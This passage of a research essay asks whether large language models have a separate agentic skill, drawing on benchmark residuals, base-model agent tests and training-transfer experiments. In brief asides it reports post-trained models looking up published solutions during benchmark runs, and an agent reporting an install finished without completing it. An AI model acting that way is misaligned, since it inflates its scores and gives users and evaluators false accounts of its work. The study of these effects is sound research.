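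Moonshot AI chose the six benchmarks and built two of them, so the average gain probably overstates the improvement. According to SemiAnalysis, the company had published results for Kimi K2.6 on SWE-bench Verified, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and other public tests but did not rerun them for Kimi K2.7 Code. Those tests would show what the model lost by specialising. Moonshot AI recommends Kimi K2.6 for writing, analysis and conversation, which suggests that K2.7 Code did lose some ability. The loss on science questions can't have been very large, because LLMBase's *K2.7 Code*, which reprints results from Artificial Analysis, lists the model's GPQA score as 89.6%, close to the 90.4% that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

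OpenAI's Codex models, which the company trains for programming in its Codex scaffold, don't show the same pattern on METR's tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex has an ECI 2.9 points higher than the general-purpose GPT-5.2, which at the regression's rate implies a horizon about 1.5 times as long. But its corrected horizon is about the same as those of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model with almost the same ECI as GPT-5.3-Codex. METR's tasks therefore show no advantage from the specialised training, perhaps because OpenAI's general-purpose models already receive much of the same training.

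In an older case, the residual fell from +1.03 doublings for the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to +0.82 for the October 2024 version. The time horizon grew, but slightly less than the rise in the ECI predicted. A larger residual would have been natural, because Anthropic released the October version together with a feature for operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

The October version's ECI of 134.3 is uncertain, with an interval of 129.9 to 138.7, and if the true value were 131, the residual would have grown to about +1.5. But the first version already had a horizon twice as long as predicted. If agentic training explains that, Anthropic must have done that training before June 2024.

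### Differences that exist before post-training

A rival explanation is that some base models are better suited to becoming agents, and post-training only brings this out. Yu and colleagues successfully predicted agentic scores from base models, which fits that view. Qin, Huang and colleagues went further in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) by running base models as agents. Several of these researchers had earlier developed APTBench.

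A base model can't follow an ordinary scaffold's instructions but can continue a document, so the new method, ASAP, presents each job as an unfinished log of an agent's thoughts, commands and results. A post-trained model supplies the first three steps, and the base model writes the rest, up to 30 steps in all. The scaffold runs each command and adds the result to the log. If the model tries to submit its work before changing any file, or keeps repeating a command, it gets one hint.

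These are the success rates in percent, averaged over eight attempts per task. BrowseComp-Plus consists of research questions that require searching.

| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands scaffold | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 37.5 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 33.0 | 19.8 | 20.5 |
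| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 19.7 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 | 4.0 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1 | 4.7 | 12.5 | 14.6 |

Models differ widely in agentic performance before post-training. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 27 percentage points more of the software tasks in SWE-agent than Qwen3-30B-A3B, its predecessor of similar size from the same developer. But Qin and colleagues compared the six models only on agentic benchmarks. The newer model may be better at everything, in which case its lead would not be a residual.

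The scores also depend on the test setup. On a sample of 100 tasks, MiMo-V2.5 solved 42% with the three opening steps and 28% without them. When the researchers changed the log's format to JSON, it solved 15%. Both changes also lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's scores, but MiMo-V2.5 stayed ahead, so the comparison between the models is more reliable than the percentages.

Qin and colleagues then gave four of the base models the same further training, on 70,000 examples.

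| Model | As a base model (%) | After the same training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 | 19.6 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1 | 18.7 |

The models stayed in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24, but the gap between them narrowed. The best model's odds of solving a task were 6.8 times the worst model's before training and 2.6 times afterwards. A modest amount of training apparently made up some of the weaker models' deficit.

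Different post-training can also open a gap between base models that start out about equal. MiMo-V2.5 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B are within four points of each other as base models, and which one is ahead depends on the scaffold. Their developers' post-trained versions are 25 points apart:

| On SWE-bench Verified (%) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
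| Tasks solved | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Runs that tested the code | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Runs with an explicit submission | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Runs that changed nothing | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

The base versions already explored projects, edited files and ran tests, but post-training made them much more likely to finish. On the sample of 100 tasks, the base version of MiMo-V2.5 solved 42%. It left the code unchanged in a third of its runs, and 63% of the changes it submitted were correct. If it had submitted a change in every run and been right equally often, it would have solved 63%. That is an upper estimate, because it probably gave up more often on harder tasks. Even so, persistence alone could account for a large part of the rise from 42% to the post-trained version's 74%.

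The two columns for each model aren't strictly comparable, because the base models had three steps written for them while the post-trained models worked in the original scaffold. Searching for published solutions could also have inflated the post-trained models' scores. Base models almost never did this, with 17 suspected cases in 24,000 runs, but Liu and Han found that post-trained DeepSeek and Qwen models did so in most attempts when they had internet access. Qin and colleagues audited only the base models' runs.

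The base model also affects how much an agent can gain from later reinforcement learning. With GRPO, a task affects the model only if some attempts pass and others fail. In SWE-agent, eight attempts per task gave mixed results on 43% of tasks for the base version of MiMo-V2.5 and on 23% for Gemma4-26B-A4B. Given the same tasks, MiMo-V2.5 would have nearly twice as many to learn from, so reinforcement learning could widen a difference that began in pre-training.

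### Agentic training before post-training

A difference between base models can be the result of agentic training. Qin and colleagues followed their own 30-billion-parameter base model through five stages of pre-training. The first two stages used ordinary text, and the second added questions with answers and examples of following instructions. The third stage introduced records resembling agents' runs.

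| Point in pre-training | Length of text in training (tokens) | Agent runs included? | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of stage 2 | 8,000 | no | 10.2 |
| Two-thirds through stage 3 | 32,000 | yes | 23.0 |
| End of stage 3 | 32,000 | yes | 27.3 |
| End of stage 4 | 128,000 | yes | 30.0 |
| End of stage 5 | 256,000 | yes | 30.7 |

The score nearly tripled in the third stage, but the developers introduced agent runs and longer texts at the same time. A model that has seen only short texts will struggle with a long log whatever else it has learned, so some of the gain must come from the longer texts.

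The last third of that stage is a better test, since neither change was new by then. The agentic score rose by 4.4 points while the average of the general benchmarks rose by 0.09. But in the last third of the first stage, before training included any agent runs, the agentic score rose by 2.2 points and the general average by only 0.25. Agentic ability can therefore grow faster than general scores during training on ordinary text, so agent runs probably explain only part of the later gain.

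The model's behavior shows that it learned more than how to format tool calls. In the second stage, the share of tool calls that were valid rose from 80% to 97%, but the model still solved only 10% of the tasks. In the third stage, the share of runs with a usable code change rose from 36% to 64%, and the share of those changes that solved the task rose from 28% to 43%. This partly answers the doubt about Sun and colleagues' small models, whose gains could have come from learning to write tool calls correctly.

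A difference between base models thus rules out only later training as its cause, and agentic training during pre-training could still explain it. Separating the two explanations for a released model would require knowing what was in its pre-training data.

### What developers disclose

Developers disclose more about their results than about their agentic training data. Moonshot AI's announcement of Kimi K2.7 Code gives the model's size, context length, prices and test settings, but not its training data. SemiAnalysis reports that the earlier Kimi K2.5 went through continued pre-training on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, but that total doesn't show how many, if any, came from agents' runs.

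Qin and colleagues disclose more about their own model. They name the stage at which agent runs entered training, but not the number of runs or their share of the data. They also describe how other developers judge base models. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, chose the base for its Composer 2 model by measuring how well candidates predicted code from real projects. DeepSeek has explored a similar measure using agents' runs. Both developers evidently think some base models will make better agents than others, and select for this before post-training begins.

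Outsiders can't test whether larger residuals go with more agentic training without knowing how much of it each developer does. Results from Sun and colleagues and from Shi and colleagues suggest that even these figures would predict residuals poorly, because the kind of data and how it is arranged can matter more than the amount.

The evidence that training causes the residuals is strongest for models that few people use. A change in mid-training data produced nearly all of the shift away from the prediction in Sun and colleagues' models of up to 7 billion parameters. Qin and colleagues' own model shows a similar shift on real software tasks, though longer texts explain an unknown share of it. For Kimi K2.7 Code, the cause is almost certainly some form of specialised training, but the size of the effect depends on Moonshot AI's choice of tests.

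The evidence that agentic training produced the Claude models' advantage is indirect. Their advantage in the regression is 0.87 doublings, equivalent to about 4 ECI points. Specialising Kimi had an effect of 2 to 4 points, according to Moonshot AI's figures, so training could plausibly produce an advantage of that size. This doesn't show that it did, because part of the advantage could come from METR's scaffold or from differences in effort settings.

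Gemini 2.5 Pro's shortfall of 1.16 doublings is equivalent to nearly 6 ECI points. Less agentic training at Google could explain it, as could extensive training on reasoning, which seems to have caused a shortfall in DeepSeek-R1 too. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, since both raise the general score relative to the agentic one.

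## Is there one agentic skill or several?

Developers train agents on particular kinds of task, such as fixing software or answering customers. If these tasks all draw on one agentic skill, a model that beats its predicted score on one kind should also do so on the others, and training on one kind should improve performance on the rest. A fair test compares residuals (the differences between actual and predicted scores) instead of raw scores, or compares tasks that differ only in whether the model has to act.

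### School mathematics with the facts hidden

*GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes school mathematics problems from GSM8K and removes the facts needed to solve them. Each fact is rewritten as a document, such as a receipt or an inventory log, and stored in a searchable database. The model receives only the question, for example how much someone spent in total, and has to search for the amounts. The average problem needs about four documents, and each search returns five.

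Zhu and colleagues kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved when it had all the documents, so the mathematics is easy. When the models had to search for the facts, GPT-5's score fell by about 33 percentage points to 67%, and DeepSeek-V3's fell by up to 80 points to 19%. Both must therefore have solved close to 100% of the problems when they had the documents.

Across the 12 models, those that searched longer solved more problems, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between tool calls per problem and score. DeepSeek-V3 averaged less than one call per problem, so it sometimes answered without looking anything up. But when Zhu and colleagues made three open-weight models search longer by telling them to continue each time they tried to stop, the models' scores barely rose.

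The researchers then sorted the searches by topic. A model could move to a new topic, stay on the same one, or return to an earlier one. Models that returned more often scored higher. Zhu and colleagues gave four models a "revisit" tool, which worked exactly like the ordinary search but came with instructions to go back to earlier queries. Adding tools of this kind generally raised scores, though for two of the models it helped no more than a prompt to think longer. Returning to a topic takes at least three calls, so the share of returns is partly another measure of how soon a model stops searching.

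Since the models solve nearly all the problems when they have the facts, that version can't show which model is more capable overall. The ECI can, and for five of the models there are also residuals from the regression on METR's software tasks:

| Model | ECI | Residual on METR's tasks (doublings) | GSM-Agent score (%) | Tool calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | −0.18 | 67 | 10.0 |
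| o3 | 147.1 | −0.17 | 68 | 13.3 |
| Grok 4 | 146.9 | +0.13 | 53 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145.8 | −1.16 | 38 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 142.3 | +0.51 | 56 | 7.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell furthest short on METR's tasks, also has the lowest score here. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 18 points higher, even though its ECI is 3.5 points lower. Looking up receipts has little in common with writing software, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's weak results on both are some evidence of a shared skill. Formatting explains part of the gap, because Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its answer in the required format in only 82% of runs. If the remaining runs had succeeded as often as the correctly formatted ones, its score would be about 47%, still the lowest of the five.

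The other models fit the idea less well. Grok 4 and o3 have almost the same ECI, and Grok 4 had a slightly longer time horizon, but o3 scored 15 points higher on GSM-Agent.

### Planning, action and feedback

*From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides agentic mathematics into three skills. Planning means choosing the steps of a solution. Action means carrying out a single step, such as a calculation or a translation into the proof language Lean. Feedback means judging a partly finished solution, finding its first mistake and suggesting a repair. The table compares scores on these skills with scores on AIME 2025, a competition in which only the final answer counts.

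| Model | AIME 2025 (%) | Planning | Action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0 | 41.0 | 89.3 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.7 | 34.2 | 80.6 | 48.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 95.7 | 29.0 | 64.5 | 29.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9 | 46.1 | 67.4 | 40.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4.7 tie on AIME, but Gemini 3 Pro scores 16 points higher in action and 19 points higher in feedback. Across the seven models that Kuang and colleagues compare this way, planning scores have a rank correlation of 0.75 with feedback scores but only 0.21 with action scores. Deciding what to do might therefore be a different skill from doing it, although with only seven models, even the 0.75 correlation could be due to chance.

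Some of the scores also seem to reflect faults in the test more than missing skills. Llama 4 Maverick beats GPT-5.2 at planning, although it solves only a sixth as many competition problems. Only 4.4% of GLM-4.7's Lean statements were valid code, compared with 99.6% for the smaller Qwen3-32B, which suggests trouble with the output format. When judging whether a solution was correct, all 11 models scored between 44% and 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Kuang and colleagues also mark plans against a reference plan, so a different but valid plan can lose points. In these tests the models never use tools or act in an environment, so the results are weak evidence about agents.

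### Five levels of failure in one job

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) wrote *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* at Surge AI, a company that builds training environments. They had models do 150 realistic customer-support tasks at Corecraft, a fictional retailer of computer parts, and sorted the failures into five levels.

| Level | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Tool use | Looking for high-priority tickets, GPT-4o entered "high" as the ticket's status instead of its priority. |
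| 2. Planning | Asked who had bought a recalled product, Amazon's Nova 1 Pro searched the orders by product name. It needed to look up the product's ID first. |
| 3. Adaptability | Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database spells as one word, found nothing and reported that the shop didn't carry those cards. |
| 4. Groundedness | Told that the date was September 2025, Kimi K2 Turbo searched for the previous month's orders in 2024. |
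| 5. Common-sense reasoning | A customer mentioned the name on her account so that the agent could find it, and GPT-5 took this as a request to change the name. |

Weaker models failed mostly at the first two levels and stronger ones at the last two. Ritchie and colleagues base this on reading the records and give no counts for each level. The pattern could also arise without separate skills, because a model that picks the wrong tool never reaches the point where common sense matters.

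One way to tell agentic skills from general capability is to ask whether the model would still fail outside the agentic task. Anyone could show GPT-5 the customer's message and ask what she wants, without giving it tools, so common-sense reasoning looks like general capability. Adaptability is the best candidate for a separate agentic skill, since it matters only when the environment returns something unexpected. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the same empty result for "Vortex Labs" and tried other searches. Planning and groundedness are harder to classify because they draw on ordinary reasoning, but long tasks require far more of both than short questions do.

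Calling tools correctly seems to be separate from reasoning. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a small Qwen model's GPQA score from 57.2% to 61.8%, while its score on a test of tool calls went from 63.9% to 63.1%. But calling tools correctly is a fairly shallow skill, such as knowing which field takes a ticket's priority, and it isn't enough to get an agent through a long job.

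GPT-5 completed 57% of the Corecraft tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 19%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECI is 4.2 points lower, which on benchmarks with slopes of 0.08 to 0.21 would reduce a score of 57% to between 35% and 49%. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore did worse at customer support than its ECI predicts, as it did at software and at looking up facts.

### How stable is a strength within one job?

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, tested models on two further sets of Corecraft tasks, with stricter marking. Scores aren't comparable across the three sets, but the models' rankings should be.

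| Model | 150 tasks, December 2025 (%) | 150 tasks held out from training (%) | Later, larger task set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61 | 25 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 30 | not given |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 25 | 14 |

GPT-5.2 leads Gemini 3 Pro by a wide margin on two of the sets. On the third, it ties with Gemini 3 Pro and falls behind GPT-5. Reasoning effort may partly explain this. On the later set, Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 22% to 31% depending on its reasoning setting.

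If models change places this much within one simulated company, a weak correlation between two different jobs is poor evidence that the jobs need different skills. The size of the effect follows from a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose lasting differences between models cause half the variation in residuals on each test, a reliability of 0.5. Even if a single skill caused all those differences, the residuals on any two tests would correlate at only 0.5.

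### Differences between kinds of task

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software tasks, programming puzzles, mathematics competitions and science questions. On OSWorld and WebArena, where the model operates a desktop or a website, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or about two minutes. These shorter horizons were growing at a similar rate, but were about two years behind.

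The estimates for computer use are rough. For OSWorld, METR had only each model's overall score, so it had to assume a slope for the success curve, and the scores came from different scaffolds. OSWorld's developers found that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures they examined. Those errors reflect problems with vision and control rather than planning, but they can't explain the short horizons on WebArena, where models can read the page as text.

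In these results, models performed at a similar level on agentic software tasks and exam questions, but at a different level on computer use. Whether a task was agentic mattered less than whether it involved a screen or a web page. But a difference in level doesn't by itself show that there are separate skills. People swim 100 metres more slowly than they run it, yet the fastest runners could still be the fastest swimmers. If the skills were separate, models would rank differently from one kind of task to another.

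Models sometimes change rank from one kind of agentic task to another. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench but got a lower rating for office work. On the later set of Corecraft tasks, the programming model GPT-5.2-Codex scored 20.1% and the general-purpose GPT-5.2 scored 29.7%, even though the Codex model ran at a higher effort setting. However, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-axis model fits freelance projects, a game and software repair onto a single agentic axis, so these long tasks have something in common.

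### Does training on one kind of task help with another?

Training experiments give more direct evidence, because researchers can test the same model before and after training. Surge AI ran two. In one, described in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, web research and calendars, none of them about software. The model first imitated 3,000 good runs by Kimi K2.6, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward equal to the share of each task's criteria it met. In the other, Mehta and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GLM-4.6 on 1,000 Corecraft tasks.

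*SkyRL-Agent* (2025) describes transfer in the reverse direction, from software tasks to other kinds of tasks, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), Liu, Guan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and tested it on ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text.

The table gives the factor by which training multiplied the odds of success. The last column gives the logarithm of each factor as a percentage of the logarithm for the kind of task the model trained on. These percentages would all be 100% if there were one skill and every benchmark responded to it equally, while entirely separate skills would give zero.

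| Trained on | Tested on | Before (%) | After (%) | Odds multiplied by | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Other tasks of the same kind | 10.0 | 27.5 | 3.4 | 100% |
| Office work | Toolathlon (long tasks in many programs) | 22.2 | 31.8 | 1.6 | 40% |
| Office work | SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5 | 26.3 | 1.4 | 26% |
| Customer support | Other Corecraft tasks | 25.4 | 36.8 | 1.7 | 100% |
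| Customer support | Toolathlon | 18.8 | 25.6 | 1.5 | 74% |
| Customer support | τ²-Bench, retail | 68.7 | 76.1 | 1.5 | 69% |
| Software repair | SWE-bench Verified | 24.4 | 39.4 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Software repair | Terminal-Bench | 13.8 | 16.3 | 1.2 | 28% |
| Software repair | WebArena | 15.8 | 17.0 | 1.1 | 13% |
| Software repair | BrowseComp-Plus | 18.1 | 19.4 | 1.1 | 12% |
| Online shopping | WebShop | 34.4 | 58.0 | 2.6 | 100% |
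| Online shopping | ALFWorld | 25.8 | 10.8 | 0.35 | negative |

Most of the gains partly carry over to other tasks. The percentages are imprecise, and gains on familiar tasks come partly from learning to use particular tools, which can't help elsewhere. The gains from software repair are the weakest evidence. They amount to two tasks out of 80 on Terminal-Bench and about ten out of more than 800 on each of WebArena and BrowseComp-Plus.

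The gain on software tasks from training on office work is harder to attribute to chance. The trained model solved 77 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that it had failed before. Its total rose by only about 42, so it must have failed around 35 that it had previously solved. A split of 77 to 35 would rarely happen by chance. Still, the result comes from a single training run, and Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that such training works. The model may also have picked up general working habits by imitating Kimi K2.6, in which case the office tasks themselves explain less of the gain.

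Neither of Surge AI's experiments included knowledge tests, so some of the transfer could be a gain in general capability. Better reasoning alone is unlikely to explain the transfer, because mathematics training did little to improve tool calls.

### Near and distant tasks

Gains carry over best between tasks that involve similar activities. *ReTerm* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model trained for command-line work. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 20.2% to 34.8%, a relative gain of about 70%, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 45.2% to 58.4%. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) also reports that command-line training helped with software repair, as long as the scaffold stayed the same.

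Training on one task does not always help much with another on the same subject. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) found that training on writing documentation for a whole project improved software repair more than training on short standalone programs did. Documentation and repair both require finding one's way around a project. Training on longer runs also helped more than the same amount of training on shorter ones.

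A model can do much worse at the same task when its scaffold changes. *SkyRL-Agent* compares its model with Kimi-Dev and SWE-Swiss, which were trained to repair software in a fixed sequence of steps. Both models scored far below their published results when they had to choose their own tool calls. Training may therefore partly teach a model how to work in one particular scaffold.

### Habits that carry over

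After its training on office tasks, Surge AI's model ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts at software tasks, up from 38%, and it reread less. Its changes added 112 lines on average, down from 416. In one task that changed a component of a chat program, the untrained model checked that its new functions were available but left other code calling the old ones. The trained model searched for the old calls and updated them. It had learned the same kind of checking on office tasks. When it copied a library catalogue out of a spreadsheet, for example, it compared two versions to make sure no rows were missing.

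Ritchie and colleagues call this ability to stay on track "goal-directed execution" and suggest that all long tasks require it. They did not vary the features of the training tasks, so they can't say which feature produced the ability.

*InfiniteWeb* (2026) reports a similar change in models trained on artificial websites. They improved on every part of OSWorld, including office programs and image editing. When asked to install Spotify, the untrained model found it in the software store and said the task was done without clicking "Install". The trained model finished the installation. In another task, the untrained model scrolled through a list of languages, didn't see Arabic and gave up, while the trained model typed the name into the search box.

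So persistence and checking seem to be shared across different kinds of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this pattern, since it stopped after about three tool calls on GSM-Agent and accepted an empty search result at Corecraft. But the open-weight models on GSM-Agent showed that persistence alone is not enough.

### When training on one task harms another

Training on WebShop more than halved success on ALFWorld. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, lowered ALFWorld success from 25.8% to 20.5% and WebShop success from 34.4% to 15.0%. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) reports smaller losses on customer service after training on web search, and vice versa. Its models were also learning to predict their own next tool call, which may have contributed to the losses.

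These losses look more like forgetting than a conflict between skills. Liu and colleagues repeated the WebShop training with a model that had first been trained on examples from several environments, including ALFWorld. Its success rate on ALFWorld fell only from 21.9% to 17.0%. When they also added irrelevant details to WebShop's pages during training, so that the model had to pick out what mattered, its success rate on ALFWorld rose to 25.8%. The realism of the training environment made little difference, and training on Sokoban preserved other abilities better than training on the more lifelike ALFWorld did.

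A mixture of tasks can even beat specialised training on the specialist's own ground. *Agent Data Protocol* (2025) compares the two using small Qwen models:

| Benchmark | Specialised data only (%) | Mixture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 11.0 | 16.6 |
| WebArena | 16.0 | 20.1 |
| AgentBench, operating-system tasks | 21.5 | 25.7 |
| GAIA | 0.6 | 9.1 |

The untrained model scored 7.3% on GAIA, so training on the narrower data nearly eliminated an ability that the mixture slightly improved. The mixture may also have contained more data, which would explain some of its advantage.

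Mixed training makes it harder to tell from released models whether there is one agentic skill or several. If a developer trains a model on software, office work and customer service together, the model can do better on all three than its general benchmark scores predict, even if each draws on a different skill. Claude models could be good at many kinds of agentic task because one skill underlies them all, or because Anthropic worked on each of them.

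## What can the size of a residual show about a separate agentic skill?

A separate agentic skill would produce residuals, but so would other things. A simple equation sets them apart:

agentic score = w × general capability + specific part + error

All quantities are in standard deviations, so a score of 1 is one standard deviation above the average model. The weight w is how much the agentic score tends to rise when general capability rises by one standard deviation. The specific part is a lasting strength or weakness on the agentic test that general capability doesn't account for. Error is the part of the score that would change if testers repeated the measurement with other tasks, another run or another scaffold.

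Researchers cannot directly observe general ability or a separate agentic skill. They have only an agentic score and an imperfect general score, so the residual combines any separate agentic skill with the errors in both scores.

### How much room is there for a separate skill?

Suppose general and agentic scores correlate at 0.90. The general score then accounts for 81% of the variance in agentic scores (0.90 squared) and leaves 19% unexplained. A typical residual is the square root of 0.19, or about 0.44 standard deviations. If the agentic scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a typical residual is about 6.5 points.

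Some of the 19% is error. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities corrects for it. If both reliabilities are 0.95, the corrected correlation is:

0.90 / √(0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.95

Squaring that correlation gives about 0.90, so only about 10% of the true variance in agentic scores is not shared with general scores. Of the original 19 percentage points of unexplained variance, about 10 come from this unshared part, 5 from error in the agentic score and 4 from error in the general score.

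The answer depends heavily on the assumed reliability:

| Reliability of both scores | Corrected correlation | Specific share of true variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 0.92 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0% |

The right reliability to use depends on whether the agent is the model alone or the model with its scaffold. Hardy and colleagues estimated a reliability of at most 0.84 for models alone, lower than for fixed combinations of model and scaffold. Two scores with reliabilities of 0.84 and 0.95 would correlate at only about 0.89 even if they measured exactly the same ability. If the observed correlation were 0.90, measurement error would therefore account for the whole residual, leaving none to attribute to a separate agentic skill.

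The unexplained variance also need not reflect an agentic skill, since Haznitrama and colleagues found about as much of it on exam questions as on agentic benchmarks. Evidence for a separate agentic skill would have to be variance that several agentic benchmarks share with each other but not with exam questions.

The unexplained percentage of variance also depends on which models are included. If the same example, with a correlation of 0.90, included only models whose general capability varied a third as much, the residuals would be as large as before. The correlation would still fall to 0.57, and the unexplained share would rise from 19% to 68%, without any change in the models' agentic skill.

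### Why a small residual doesn't rule out a separate skill

In an Epoch AI article on the Claudiness component, Burnham asks why a single dimension accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores, and describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and improving each one takes completely separate work. Developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

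The history of AI has examples that resemble each world. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict the next word of lightly filtered web text, beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores would look much the same whether or not agentic ability is separate from exam ability, because developers improve both over time. Suppose training one ability does nothing for the other, but developers raise each by one unit a year. Suppose also that models are released evenly over five years, and that each ability varies independently around its trend with a standard deviation of 0.5. The two abilities would still correlate at 0.89 across all the models.

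If release dates alone explained that correlation, it would be zero among models released on the same day. After Krakauer's adjustment for release dates, the five non-agentic benchmarks still had an average correlation of 0.71. This doesn't rule out the contingent world, because a developer with more money and staff than its rivals can work harder on every ability at once, which would also produce correlations among models of the same age.

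Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. Spearman explained this by proposing a single general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson replied that each test may draw on many small abilities, and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. Krakauer therefore distinguishes a general factor that only summarises scores from one that causes them.

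Thomson's idea suits benchmarks well. Song and colleagues point out that SWE-bench requires planning, writing code and checking it, all of which non-agentic tests also measure. If an agentic test drew equally on ten unrelated abilities and a set of exams shared nine of them, the two scores would correlate at 0.90 without any general ability behind them. The tenth ability, perhaps persistence after a failed command, would be a separate agentic skill, yet the residuals would still be fairly small.

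A skill can even be indispensable and leave no residual, if every current model has it to the same degree.

In a purely deep world, every residual would be error, so a residual that recurs on new agentic tests is evidence against that extreme. Burnham thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised data, such as training environments for particular industries, might be stronger evidence for the contingent world than the Claudiness component. He notes, however, that training on such data could still improve other abilities. The experiments in which office or customer-support training partly carried over to other work fit neither extreme.

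Burnham suggests finding a benchmark of something unusual that no developer has prepared for and checking whether it correlates with general capability. A high correlation would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when top models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of tests.

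Krakauer reasoned that a real division between abilities should persist from one generation of models to the next. He compared models released between March 2023 and March 2024 with those from the following six months, removing the general component from each period separately. The correlation between competition mathematics and GPQA fell from 0.92 to 0.13, while the one between school mathematics and GPQA barely changed, from −0.74 to −0.77. Krakauer concludes that a broad division between reasoning and routine execution is real and that finer groupings depend on the models. Each period included at most eight models, so even the broad division is uncertain, and none of the benchmarks was agentic. Applying the method to several agentic benchmarks and more models could show whether an agentic grouping persists as developers' priorities change.

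### Why a large residual doesn't establish one

Error alone can produce a large residual. When scaffolds and budgets differ, about two in five models with no special agentic strength would score at least five points above or below their prediction.

A general score that does not separate the models can have the same effect. Qin and colleagues found that a few models did well on every agentic benchmark and suggested that these models may have a universal "agentic ability". They also noted that the models' general scores had converged, so these few may have been more capable overall.

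Practice on one kind of task can also be mistaken for an ability. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba with versions that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. The published scores of the further-trained versions were 27 points higher on average.

Wang and Heckel then gave every model, including the original, the same practice before testing it. Each model first did reinforcement learning on one problem with a known answer, which taught it the format. It then practised on the benchmark's questions without seeing the answers. It attempted each question several times and was rewarded for attempts that matched its most common answer. After this practice, the 27-point gap almost disappeared.

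Wang and Heckel let models practise on half the questions and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models had not simply memorised the test. Training models to imitate the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did give them a lasting advantage. The method therefore doesn't erase every difference between models, and an advantage that remains after it is more likely to be a real ability.

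*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* applies a related method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, giving every model the same training for a benchmark before testing the model on it. The model rankings were then more similar across benchmarks. Some of the differences between rankings, which would otherwise appear as residuals, therefore reflect how familiar each model was with the tests.

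Wang and Heckel's comparison covered only small models and mathematics, so it can't show how much of Claude's advantage comes from familiarity. The same design would work for agents. Researchers could give every model equal practice in a scaffold and then recalculate the residuals. Qin and colleagues did something close to this with four base models, and the gap between the best and worst models narrowed but didn't disappear.

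Whether an advantage comes from practice matters for the claim that there is an agentic skill, because a skill should also help with agentic tasks the model never practised. It may not matter to someone choosing a model.

### Three meanings of "separable"

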